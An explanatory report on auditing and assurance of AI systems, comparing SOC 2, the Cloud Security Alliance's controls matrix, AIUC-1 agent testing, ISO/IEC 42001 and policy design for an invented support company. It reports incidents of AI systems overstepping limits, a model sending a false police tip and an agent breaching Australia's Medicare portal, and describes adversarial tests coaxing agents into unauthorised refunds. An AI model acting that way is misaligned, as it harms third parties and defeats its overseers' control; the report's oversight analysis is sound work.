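The AICPA is taking comments on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants may adopt them early. For most of 2027, then, a SOC 2 report will cover AI controls in detail only if the supplier and its accountant choose to include them. The AICPA is also consulting on how suppliers should describe their systems in a SOC 2 report (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2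 Description Criteria*, 2026).

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a more detailed list in its AI Controls Matrix. The first version, from July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 areas. The Alliance also publishes steps for auditors, with separate guidelines for each role in the supply chain. The invented company is an "application provider", and the developer whose language model it uses is a "model provider".

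Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor checks secure development by first interviewing the responsible staff and reviewing the company's policies. The auditor then asks the company for a complete list of the models it developed or changed during the period, and compares the list with training logs and release records, which helps catch any models the company left out. The auditor picks a sample from the list and looks for evidence that each model went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release.

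The matrix therefore requires the company to test its models, while the auditor mostly inspects the records of those tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also has auditors look for records of attacks staged by independent specialists and check that application controls get an independent audit at least every 12 months. The Alliance runs a public registry where companies can post self-assessments, which customers should not mistake for an outside auditor's report.

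### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for them. Unlike the other standards described here, it makes outside testing of the AI system a condition of the certificate. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society.

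Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes four steps. First, the company and its auditor agree which agent to assess. The auditor then reviews evidence such as policies and monitoring arrangements. The third step is technical testing, which includes attempts to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, the auditor writes the report and AIUC issues the certificate. The company fixes weaknesses along the way, so the certificate covers the repaired agent. A customer who wants to know how the agent behaved before the fixes should ask whether the report includes the failures found in the first round.

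AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses the risk of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund to show how a control and a test fit together. The company provides the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction limits, and the records of the agent's tool use. It may also require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority. The report records the pass mark, the findings, the repairs and the retest. If the invented company ever let its assistant pay refunds, a customer would learn far more from this combination than from a written refund policy.

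Certified companies have published some figures on the testing. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, reported more than 900 technical tests on its agent aIQ Capture. Intercom, which makes a customer-service agent called Fin, describes quarterly adversarial testing across more than a thousand risk scenarios. Neither announcement gives the number of failures or the pass mark, so the totals show how much testing was done but not how well the agents performed. Even if an agent passes 300 refund tests out of 300, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of tests. That estimate assumes the tests resemble what customers ask.

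The certificate is valid for 12 months, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the agent must also undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces the requirement on invented facts, which is mandatory and has the same quarterly minimum. Quarterly testing is much more frequent than an annual audit, but the invented company would still make about 300 changes between tests. In its submission, AIUC recommended that financial institutions reassess the affected parts of a system after a material change, including a change to the model, its instructions, information sources or permissions. Many of the company's 1,200 changes would fit that description. A customer should therefore ask a certified supplier which changes trigger a new test before the next quarterly one. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so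 two certificates issued a year apart may be based on different requirements.

The main objection to AIUC-1 concerns AIUC's many roles. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The supplier also chooses and pays the auditor. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated some ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear losses if certified agents failed. That is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how many certified agents AIUC insures and how much of each loss it keeps. Suppliers also contribute to the standard. Intercom, which is certified against it,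 calls itself a founding technical contributor.

Zeltser raises two further problems that a customer can check. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Documents alone can also satisfy some of the controls on safety and effects on society, even though the standard's main attraction is testing.

Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC had formed a partnership to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, describes the certification as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The partnership could answer part of Zeltser's objection if accountants do the work under their profession's independence rules, because AIUC would no longer be the only body vouching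 for the auditors.

### Standards for the auditor

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to audits of all kinds of management systems. They must be impartial and may not advise a client on building the management system they certify. They audit a new client in two stages, first checking the documents and the client's readiness, then checking whether the system works in practice. Someone outside the audit team decides whether to certify.

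After that, Bureau Veritas' *Technical Terms and Conditions for Certification Services* (2022) provide for a surveillance audit every calendar year and a review of the certification every three years. At its rate of change, the invented company would make 3,600 changes between certification reviews.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) added requirements for certifiers of AI management systems in July 2025, after the first certifiers had started work. According to Sensiba, the US accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and approved Sensiba in May 2025. A customer looking at an early certificate should ask whether an accreditation body has since checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

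Accountants follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* internationally and the AICPA's attestation standards in the United States. The AICPA's AT-C 105 applies to all attestation work, and AT-C 205 covers examinations that give reasonable assurance. The AICPA proposed changes to both in February 2026, and these were still drafts in August. One reason for the changes, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*, is that clients increasingly want assurance on subjects other than financial statements.

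An auditor who isn't an accountant can also use *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, but only if the auditor's firm follows rules on ethics and quality that are at least as demanding as the accounting profession's. A small laboratory that is excellent at attacking language models may not have such rules, but it could still do the technical testing as an expert working for the auditor.

In practice, certifiers and accountants differ in what they can measure against. A certifier working on ISO/IEC 42001 decides whether a management system meets that standard. An accountant can report on almost any subject, including a company's promise on its own website, as long as suitable criteria exist. This makes accountants' rules well suited to audits of frontier AI frameworks. But neither set of rules covers how to test a language model, such as how many questions to ask or how to choose them.

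Following good rules also doesn't guarantee careful work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that accounting firms now perform so many SOC 2 engagements that the AICPA has issued guidance to the accountants who review other firms' work. Zeltser adds that firms competing for repeat business have promised "fast and easy" audits.

### Whether the criteria are fit to use

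Before accepting an engagement, an auditor working under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* must decide whether the criteria are suitable. The standard has five tests, and a developer's own frontier AI framework can fail any of them:

- Relevant criteria help readers make their decisions. A commitment to employ 50 safety researchers is easy to check, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the developer released a dangerous model.
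- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. A framework fails if it covers models only from public release, because staff may have used a model internally for months by then.
- Reliable criteria lead different auditors to similar conclusions from the same evidence. "Appropriate testing" fails, since one auditor might accept two tests and another might expect 200.
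- Neutral criteria do not favour a particular result. A developer that sets its danger threshold just above its latest model's score has made sure that the model passes. A clause that lets the developer drop a safeguard whenever a competitor does so raises the same concern.
- Understandable criteria make sense to the people who will read the report. If a threshold is "level 4" on a test the developer has never published, the auditor may understand it, but the public cannot.

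The AICPA's standards use a similar list: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Both sets of rules also require that readers have access to the criteria.

Auditors can normally presume that criteria are suitable if a law contains them or if a recognised expert body issued them after an open process. This presumption covers ISO/IEC 42001 but not a framework that a developer wrote for itself, which the auditor has to examine clause by clause. AIUC-1 is harder to classify because a private company writes it with help from a consortium that includes some of the company's customers.

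An audit against a vague framework is easy to pass, so a careless developer can look better than a careful one to readers who compare only the auditors' conclusions. Suppose two developers each test a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The first developer's framework requires only "appropriate testing", and its staff run two tests in an afternoon. An auditor may think this reckless, but nothing in the framework rules it out. The second developer's framework requires 12 named tests over at least six weeks, and its staff finish all 12 in five weeks. The auditor reports a deviation for the second developer and none for the first, although the second tested its model far more thoroughly.

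The assurance rules offer some protection against this. If the criteria are unsuitable and the developer won't change them, a private firm working under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* should decline the engagement. It can instead limit its conclusion to the parts of the framework that are precise enough to audit, and it should state clearly which parts it left out. The second option is more useful to readers because they learn which commitments can't be tested. But Illinois doesn't require auditors to use this standard, so a developer turned down by one firm could look for another that works under looser rules.

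Developers can fairly argue for some flexibility, because the best tests for a model released next year may not exist yet, and a framework that names only today's tests could force staff to run obsolete ones. The framework can therefore leave the choice of tests open, but it should still specify who makes the choice, when they make it, and whether they must record their reasons, all of which an auditor can check.

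### Choosing a standard

An organisation can choose its standards in six steps:

1. Identify who will rely on the report, what they have to decide, and which claims they need to be sure of.
2. Check whether a law or contract already names a standard.
3. For each claim, look for a standard with a requirement that the organisation would fail if the claim were false.
4. Put that requirement through the five tests above.
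5. Find out who may audit against the standard, what document they will issue, and whether the intended reader may see it.
6. Compare the period that the document covers with how often the system changes.

The third step does most of the work, because a standard's title can be a poor guide to its contents. Suppose a large business customer of the invented company is deciding whether to renew its contract, which names no standard. It wants to know whether someone reviews every change, whether the assistant's refund advice is correct, and whether people can always reach a human agent. ISO/IEC 42001 sounds like the obvious choice for an AI company, yet the company could give wrong refund advice every day without clearly failing any of its requirements. The customer's questions point to different standards:

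| What the customer wants to know | Criteria | Rules for the auditor | Does anyone test the assistant? | Document to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a reviewer sign off each change before release? | SOC 2 security criteria, with the sign-off listed as a control | AICPA attestation standards | No | Type 2 report covering the whole year |
| Is the refund advice correct? | AIUC-1, or a maximum error rate agreed with the customer | AIUC's rules for its auditors, or ISAE 3000 | Yes | Full report with failures, plus the latest quarterly results |
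| Can people always reach a human agent? | The company's own promise, once it is precise | ISAE 3000 or AICPA attestation standards | Only its handover to staff | Assurance report on the promise |
| Does the company manage AI risks in an orderly way? | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | No | Certificate, its scope and the statement of applicability |

The company should probably start with a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which directly addresses the question about sign-offs and which the customer's purchasing staff will know how to read. The company can ask the accountant to add the promise about human agents as an extra criterion, which would avoid a separate engagement. Before doing so, it has to define "reach", because a customer who waits three hours in a queue arguably hasn't reached an agent.

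A small test of the refund advice against an agreed error rate may be enough for one customer. AIUC-1 makes more sense if several customers want evidence about the assistant, or if the company plans to let it issue refunds. Either way, the report should identify the versions of the assistant and the underlying model, because the model's developer can change the model without the company releasing anything.

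ISO/IEC 42001 can wait until a customer asks for it or the company has more AI systems to manage. Meanwhile, the company can use NIST's framework and the AI Controls Matrix, both free, to look for risks it has missed. If its SOC 2 period begins in January 2027, the existing criteria will probably apply, so the company should list its AI controls in the system description. These include the sign-offs, the limits on what the assistant can do, and the checks the company makes when the model's developer releases an update.

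## Policies and responsibilities written so that they can be checked

Whichever standard an organisation chooses, the auditor will read its written policies early, then look for evidence that staff followed them. For instance, if a company requires a risk assessment before it launches a model, the auditor may ask for the reviewer's comments on the most recent assessment, according to *Responsible AI*, the accounting firm PwC's advice to companies that use AI. Many statements that read well on a website, such as "we take safety seriously", can't be checked this way because they don't describe anything staff could record.

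### The policies an auditor asks for first

Eight policies cover most of what an auditor will want at the start. They needn't be separate documents, and a small company could fit them all into ten pages.

| Policy | What it must settle | Example from the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | What counts as an AI system, who keeps the list and when they update it | The list includes the assistant, its underlying model and a tool that summarises calls for support staff |
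| AI policy | Which uses the company allows, who answers for each system, and who approves and reviews the policy | The assistant may explain refunds but not pay them |
| Risk thresholds and acceptance | How much risk is too much, who may accept a smaller one, and for how long | The assistant may get at most 10 of 500 refund questions wrong |
| Release rules | Which changes need a test and a sign-off, and who can refuse them | A named reviewer can refuse any change |
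| Suppliers' models | What the supplier must disclose, and what happens when it changes the model | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version |
| Staff use | Which AI tools staff may use, and with what data | Staff may not paste complaints into personal chatbot accounts |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, who must hear of it and how soon | If 20 customers get the same wrong refund advice, the head of customer service hears within 24 hours |
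| Raising concerns | Who receives concerns, and how the company protects the people who raise them | A board member receives any concern about the chief executive |

The inventory matters most at the start, because staff can't apply the other policies to a system nobody has listed. PwC advises companies not to rely only on teams' own reports, since updates to ordinary software also add AI features unannounced. An auditor can compare the list with the company's software invoices. If the company pays for a transcription service that isn't on the list, other systems may be missing too.

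Frontier developers have been weakest on risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

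Even when a policy sets a number, someone has to judge what risk is tolerable. If the invented company's assistant really gets 3% of refund questions wrong, it will still pass the 500-question test about one time in nine, by luck. Someone who isn't under pressure to release the change should decide whether that is tolerable.

The invented company also buys AI from other firms. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) have auditors ask whether the company reviews a supplier's changes, such as a new model version, and whether it can return to the old version. Auditors also check that the company reviews its policies at least once a year and after any "substantial change", and that it has defined that term. For model developers, the Alliance has auditors look for formal approval by a senior leader, such as the chief risk officer.

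Channels for raising concerns are hard to judge on paper, because a lack of reports could mean either that the company has no problems or that staff don't trust the channel. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives two reasons why staff keep quiet: they fear retaliation, and they doubt that speaking up will change anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's framework for catastrophic risks, addresses the fear of retaliation by offering staff anonymous reporting and more than one recipient. If the concern is about the officer responsible for the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. AIWI analysed the company's separate document on this channel and points out that it covers only suspected breaches of the framework, leaving other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. An auditor should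 therefore ask how employees would report other misconduct.

### What makes a commitment auditable

Suppose the invented company's release policy contains the sentence "Significant changes are appropriately tested." The company can decide afterwards which changes were significant and which tests were appropriate, and the sentence doesn't make anyone responsible for a missing test. An auditable version might read:

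> The release manager runs the current 500-question refund test on every change to the assistant's model, instructions, documents or tools, within the 24 hours before release. If more than 10 answers are wrong, the reviewer refuses the change. The release manager enters the version, score and decision in the change log before release. For an urgent fix, the head of customer service may postpone the test until 48 hours after release, and must enter the reason in the log. If the fix then fails the test, the release manager withdraws it.

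This is longer and duller, but the auditor can now answer six questions:

| Feature | In the new version | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The release manager tests; the reviewer refuses | Did the right people do the work and make the decision? |
| Trigger | Any change to the model, instructions, documents or tools | Which of last year's 1,200 changes needed a test? |
| Action | Run 500 questions; refuse if more than 10 answers are wrong | Did any change go live after failing? |
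| Deadline | Within the 24 hours before release | Did the test come before the release? |
| Record | Version, score and decision in the log | Did the test cover the version that customers used? |
| Exception | The head of customer service may allow 48 hours | How often did this happen, why, and did the test follow? |

If 900 of the 1,200 changes met the trigger, and the log contains a passing test in time for 880 of them and a valid exception for another 15, the auditor has five deviations to investigate. Under the old sentence, the company could have replied that those five changes weren't significant.

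A policy needs to allow exceptions, even though they can look like a loophole. Without them, an engineer who fixes a dangerous fault at midnight has to break the policy, and staff learn that breaking it is normal. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that each exception has a reason, an approver and an expiry or review date, and that someone regularly reviews the exceptions as a group. If the head of customer service approved 300 exceptions in a year, either the rule doesn't suit the work or people no longer take it seriously.

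Commitments that depend on judgement can be made easier to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends replacing optional clauses with "if-then" commitments. Its example is a 2025 Anthropic clause under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic could instead have specified the conditions under which it must consult an expert.

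A broad aim may need several controls. For instance, to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release, a developer could name two people to monitor it, review the threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The auditor can then test a random selection of these controls.

A precisely worded rule can still be a bad one. If the 500 questions date from before the company changed its refund terms, a perfect score means little. The policy therefore also needs to specify who updates the questions and when, and the auditor still has to judge whether the test is useful.

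### Whether the responsible people have real authority

A policy can name an owner who has no power to do the job. Illinois will require auditors of large frontier developers to check for this, but the developers' published frameworks have contained little information that would help. Stelling and colleagues found that the median developer scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for the involvement of internal audit. These scores reflect what the companies had written down, so some may have had a risk officer or involved internal audit without documenting it.

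An auditor would naturally start with reporting lines. Suppose the invented company's reviewer reports to the release manager, whose bonus depends on releasing changes on time. The reviewer has the formal power to refuse a change, but each refusal costs the manager money. The auditor would ask who can overrule a refusal, whether that person has to give reasons, and who decides the reviewer's pay.

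Resources are easier to measure. A reviewer with one eight-hour day a week to check 23 changes can spend about 20 minutes on each. That may be enough for a corrected opening time, but probably not for a new set of refund instructions.

Board minutes can show whether senior people pay attention to AI risk. If the minutes "note" the AI risk report every quarter but never record a question, the board probably isn't supervising much. Minutes that record a director asking why test scores fell, and an answer at the next meeting, are better evidence of supervision. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that an audit confined to such high-level documents gives limited assurance, because it can miss what happens in daily work. The auditor should compare these documents with approval emails and interviews. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests picking one responsibility,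 such as handling exceptions, and checking whether the person who holds it made documented decisions.

The most persuasive evidence is a recorded case in which someone delayed or refused a release that the business wanted. If the reviewer approved all 1,200 changes, the auditor should find out whether the reviewer sent any back for fixes first. If not, either the engineers' work was exceptionally good or the reviewer isn't examining it properly. If the reviewer refused a release, the auditor can find out who objected, who tried to overrule the reviewer, and whether the reviewer still has the job.

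Such a case has to involve the power that the auditor is checking. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. That is good evidence that the company will hold back a product. But its chief executive announced the pause, so it doesn't show whether a safety officer could stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

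### Reading a published framework

Outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributed this partly to most frameworks being new, public information being scarce and standardised external audits being lacking. However, anyone can take the first step by reading a framework and asking what evidence would show that each commitment had been breached.

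Anthropic's policy is a good one to try. Stelling and colleagues gave an earlier version their highest score, although that was only 34%. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The "Trust" in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board.

| Commitment | Checkable? | Reason |
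|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Yes | The publication dates settle it |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Yes | Access records give the number |
| Update the board every quarter on reports of noncompliance | Yes | Board papers and minutes show whether it happened |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Partly | The deadline is exact, but it runs only from Anthropic's own determination |
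| Commission an outside review of its "main procedural commitments" about once a year | Partly | The review either exists or doesn't, but Anthropic can choose what counts as "main" |
| Get approval from the board and the Trust if comparison with other developers' risks plays "a major role" in going ahead | Partly | Minutes would show the approval, but "major" is a matter of opinion |
| "Strive to avoid" weakening its safety goals simply because it can't meet them | No | It promises only an effort, and a breach would depend on motive |
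| If clearly ahead of competitors with a highly capable model, delay as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | No | It depends on Anthropic's beliefs about its competitors and the strength of an argument |

The commitments an auditor can check are mostly about documents and who receives them. The hardest to check are those that most directly affect whether to build or release a dangerous model. An auditor could therefore find no deviations from the policy and still have little idea whether Anthropic's release decisions were sound. Anthropic is open about this, and its policy limits the yearly outside review to procedure.

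The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An auditor could at least have checked whether the safeguards existed by then. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that a flexible policy the company can change at any time requires outsiders to trust the company. The objection is fair, but the board must approve each change and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

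The changes also complicate an audit, because six versions were in force at some point between January and July 2026. Until July, for example, Anthropic had to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. The new rule requires sharing them with at least 200 staff, which is easier to check but narrower. An auditor covering the whole year has to match each event to the version that applied on that date.

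The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. An auditor would want to know whether they have ever disagreed.

A developer may also have more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. It also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. Before relying on an audit report, a reader should check which document the auditor measured the developer against.

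### Legal exposure and paperwork

A company's lawyers may well object to precise policies. Cooley, a law firm that advises on audits of this kind, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, partly because they can expose gaps between policy and practice. A precise policy makes those gaps easier to prove. A review can also show that a company knew of a possible harm and did nothing, which could help a claimant establish negligence.

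Anthropic's own experience supports arguments both for and against precise rules. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed one round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had produced better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The deadline arguably turned sensible behaviour into a breach, but it was also the reason the company noticed and disclosed the delay. The company also concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better, which it might not have learned from a promise to evaluate models "regularly".

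Vague policy wording protects a company less than it seems to. If a company's AI assistant gives hundreds of customers wrong refund advice, their lawyers will ask what testing the company did, whatever its policy required. A company that can produce its test scores and reasons is better placed than one that can only say it considered the matter. Specific wording adds legal risk mainly when it promises things that staff don't do. A company can reduce that risk by promising less, keeping those promises and including a workable exception so that urgent fixes comply with the policy.

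Companies can also separate ambitions from commitments. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments", but some have dates and tests. One goal was that, by 1 January 2027, Anthropic would be at least as good at finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal on 6 October 2026. The date is easy to check, but the result is harder to check because the test was whether the company's findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic judged that itself.

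These replies don't remove the problem. Fines for breaching one's own framework still give a cautious lawyer a reason to cut demanding commitments from it. Lawyers can run a confidential review first to find the gaps, and legal privilege may protect what they write. But a company can't use a report to reassure customers while keeping it privileged, and privilege generally doesn't hide the underlying facts. Only a minimum set by a law, a standard or a large customer stops companies from competing to promise less.

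*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* attributes much of the risk of box-ticking to vague commitments, which leave reviewers with nothing to measure. Precise rules can also lead to box-ticking if staff fill in the log without looking at the answers. They also take time to follow, and rigid controls can slow a company's response to a new risk. The invented company can save time by having its software record the version and score automatically. It should also drop any form that has never affected a decision and that no law, contract or auditor requires.

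## Operating controls and internal audit

Companies need controls that make staff and software follow their policies. For example, a rule that no change goes live without a reviewer's sign-off achieves little if the release software lets an engineer skip the reviewer. Controls leave records as they run, so an auditor can check them months later. Internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board, can find broken controls before an outside auditor does.

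### The main controls

Seven controls do most of the work of putting an AI policy into practice.

| Control | Purpose | Common failure | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Holds back a change until it has passed its tests and someone has approved it | Staff test one version and release another | Test result and approval for a numbered version; refused releases |
| Change control | Ensures that someone records and approves every change to the model, its instructions (prompts) and its filters, which block unwanted inputs or answers | It covers program code but not the instructions that staff edit on a settings page | Version history with author, time and approver |
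| Access permissions | Limit what staff, and the AI system itself, can see and do | People keep their access after changing jobs | Dated access lists; logs of use |
| Human review | Lets a person stop a bad output before it takes effect | Reviewers approve nearly everything unread | Decisions, reasons, corrections and time spent |
| Monitoring in use | Catches failures that the tests missed | Alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads | Time of each alert, who took it up and what they did |
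| Incident handling | Limits the harm and informs the people affected | Staff can't agree whether an event counts as an incident | Times of detection, escalation and notification |
| Rollback | Returns the system to an earlier version that worked | Nobody has practised it, or the person on duty may not use it | Drill records; time from decision to restoration |

A control is stronger when software enforces it. The invented company's policy lets the assistant explain refunds but not pay them. The company could put this rule in the assistant's instructions, but language models sometimes fail to follow instructions, and a persistent customer may persuade the assistant to pay. If the assistant's account in the payment system has no permission to pay refunds, it can't pay one, whatever the customer says.

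Enforcement by software also makes the auditor's work easier. The auditor can watch an engineer try to release an unapproved change on a test copy of the system. If the software blocks it, that is good evidence that all 1,200 of last year's changes were approved, provided nobody altered the approval check or switched it off during the year. The auditor therefore needs the history of the check's settings and a list of the people who can override it.

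Failures of change control are harder to spot, because a change that bypassed the log leaves no entry to examine. If an engineer uses the settings page to loosen a filter that keeps blocking customers who swear, the change log still looks complete. To catch this, someone has to compare the live system's model version, instructions and filters with the last approved set. The company could run that comparison automatically every night.

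Human review is easy to record but hard to do well. Suppose an employee must approve the assistant's replies to complaints and gets 400 of them in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds without a break. An approval rate of 99.5% could mean the replies are excellent or the employee has stopped reading them. The company can find out by adding 20 replies with known errors to the queue and holding back any the employee approves. If the employee catches only six, the company should send fewer replies for review, prioritising the riskiest.

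Monitoring often covers whatever is easiest to count, such as response time and uptime. A customer service assistant can do well on both while giving customers last year's refund terms. The company would learn more from having staff grade 50 random conversations a week than from another chart of response times.

A rollback plan may fail when it is needed. The earlier version may depend on a model that the supplier has withdrawn, or contain outdated refund terms. A drill would reveal both problems and show the auditor how long a rollback takes. The night-shift manager should also be able to roll back without a director's approval, because an unnecessary rollback usually does less harm than a late one. A rollback doesn't help customers who have already received bad advice, so someone must then find and contact them.

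### Auditing response times: two incidents from 2026

An auditor can use the dates of an incident to work out how long an organisation took to detect and report it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

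The other incident took place on 19 June, Australian time, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, drawn from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, OpenAI discovered the breach in August, which would place detection between 1 and 12 August.

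| Interval | Philadelphia police site | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 72 days | 43 to 54 days |
| Detection to notification | 9 days | 29 to 40 days |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

The totals are almost the same, but they point to different weaknesses. Most of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed the tip, so an auditor would concentrate on monitoring. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the agency about a breach it already knew of. It may have had good reasons, such as confirming the facts or looking for similar cases, and an auditor would ask for dated notes of that work. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

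Sending a notice doesn't ensure that the right person reads it. OpenAI wrote to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear for nine days. The government caused much of that delay, but a phone call to a named official might have shortened it. A company should keep a list of contacts, check that it works, and record both when it sends a notice and when the recipient acknowledges it.

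The recipient's records can also confirm the company's account. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had notified each US government agency involved in the cases it described. An auditor could test that statement by comparing Anthropic's internal list of cases with the notices it sent, and asking some of the agencies for their copies.

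An auditor can measure these delays but needs a deadline before calling any of them a deviation. The Philadelphia police reasonably called the delay "unacceptable", but that is not an audit criterion. The deadline also needs a clear starting point. Under the invented company's policy, the head of customer service must hear within 24 hours if 20 customers get the same wrong refund advice. If the 24 hours start when someone notices the problem, a company with poor monitoring could take three months to notice and still meet the deadline. If they start with the twentieth wrong answer, staff could miss the deadline before they know about the problem. The company could instead set a target for detection and a firm deadline for notification after detection.

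Average detection time leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so even a good average can be misleading. The company can test its monitoring by planting a harmless fault in a test copy of the system, without warning the monitoring staff, and timing their response.

### What internal audit adds

At the invented company, the release manager and the reviewer operate the controls. A compliance officer writes the rules, advises staff and watches the results. An internal auditor checks whether all of this works, including the compliance officer's part. To stay independent, the internal auditor shouldn't run a control, design one, or report to anyone who does.

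*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal audit could work at the largest developers. A chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits, the board approves it, and the results go directly to the board. This direct reporting matters most when the auditor finds something the chief executive would prefer to keep quiet. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risks, but it doesn't specify who must provide that assurance. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that outside assurance at frontier developers covered the company's controls as a whole, rather than only particular technical claims such as model tests and security certificates.

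Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to audit its AI management system at planned intervals, to check whether the system meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether staff have put it into practice. The company must define the criteria and scope of each audit, choose auditors who can be impartial, and keep evidence of the results. It must report those results to the relevant managers, but the clause doesn't require a report to the board.

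The clause also doesn't require a permanent department. A small company could hire a contractor, or train someone from the finance team to audit the release process. It shouldn't wait until after certification to start internal audits, because the certifier checks at the first stage whether the company is planning and carrying them out.

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into models, the systems around them, and governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but can miss technical failures. The paper's example is Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and written incident procedures. It still left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them in a huge data breach in 2017.

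### Staffing, frequency and access

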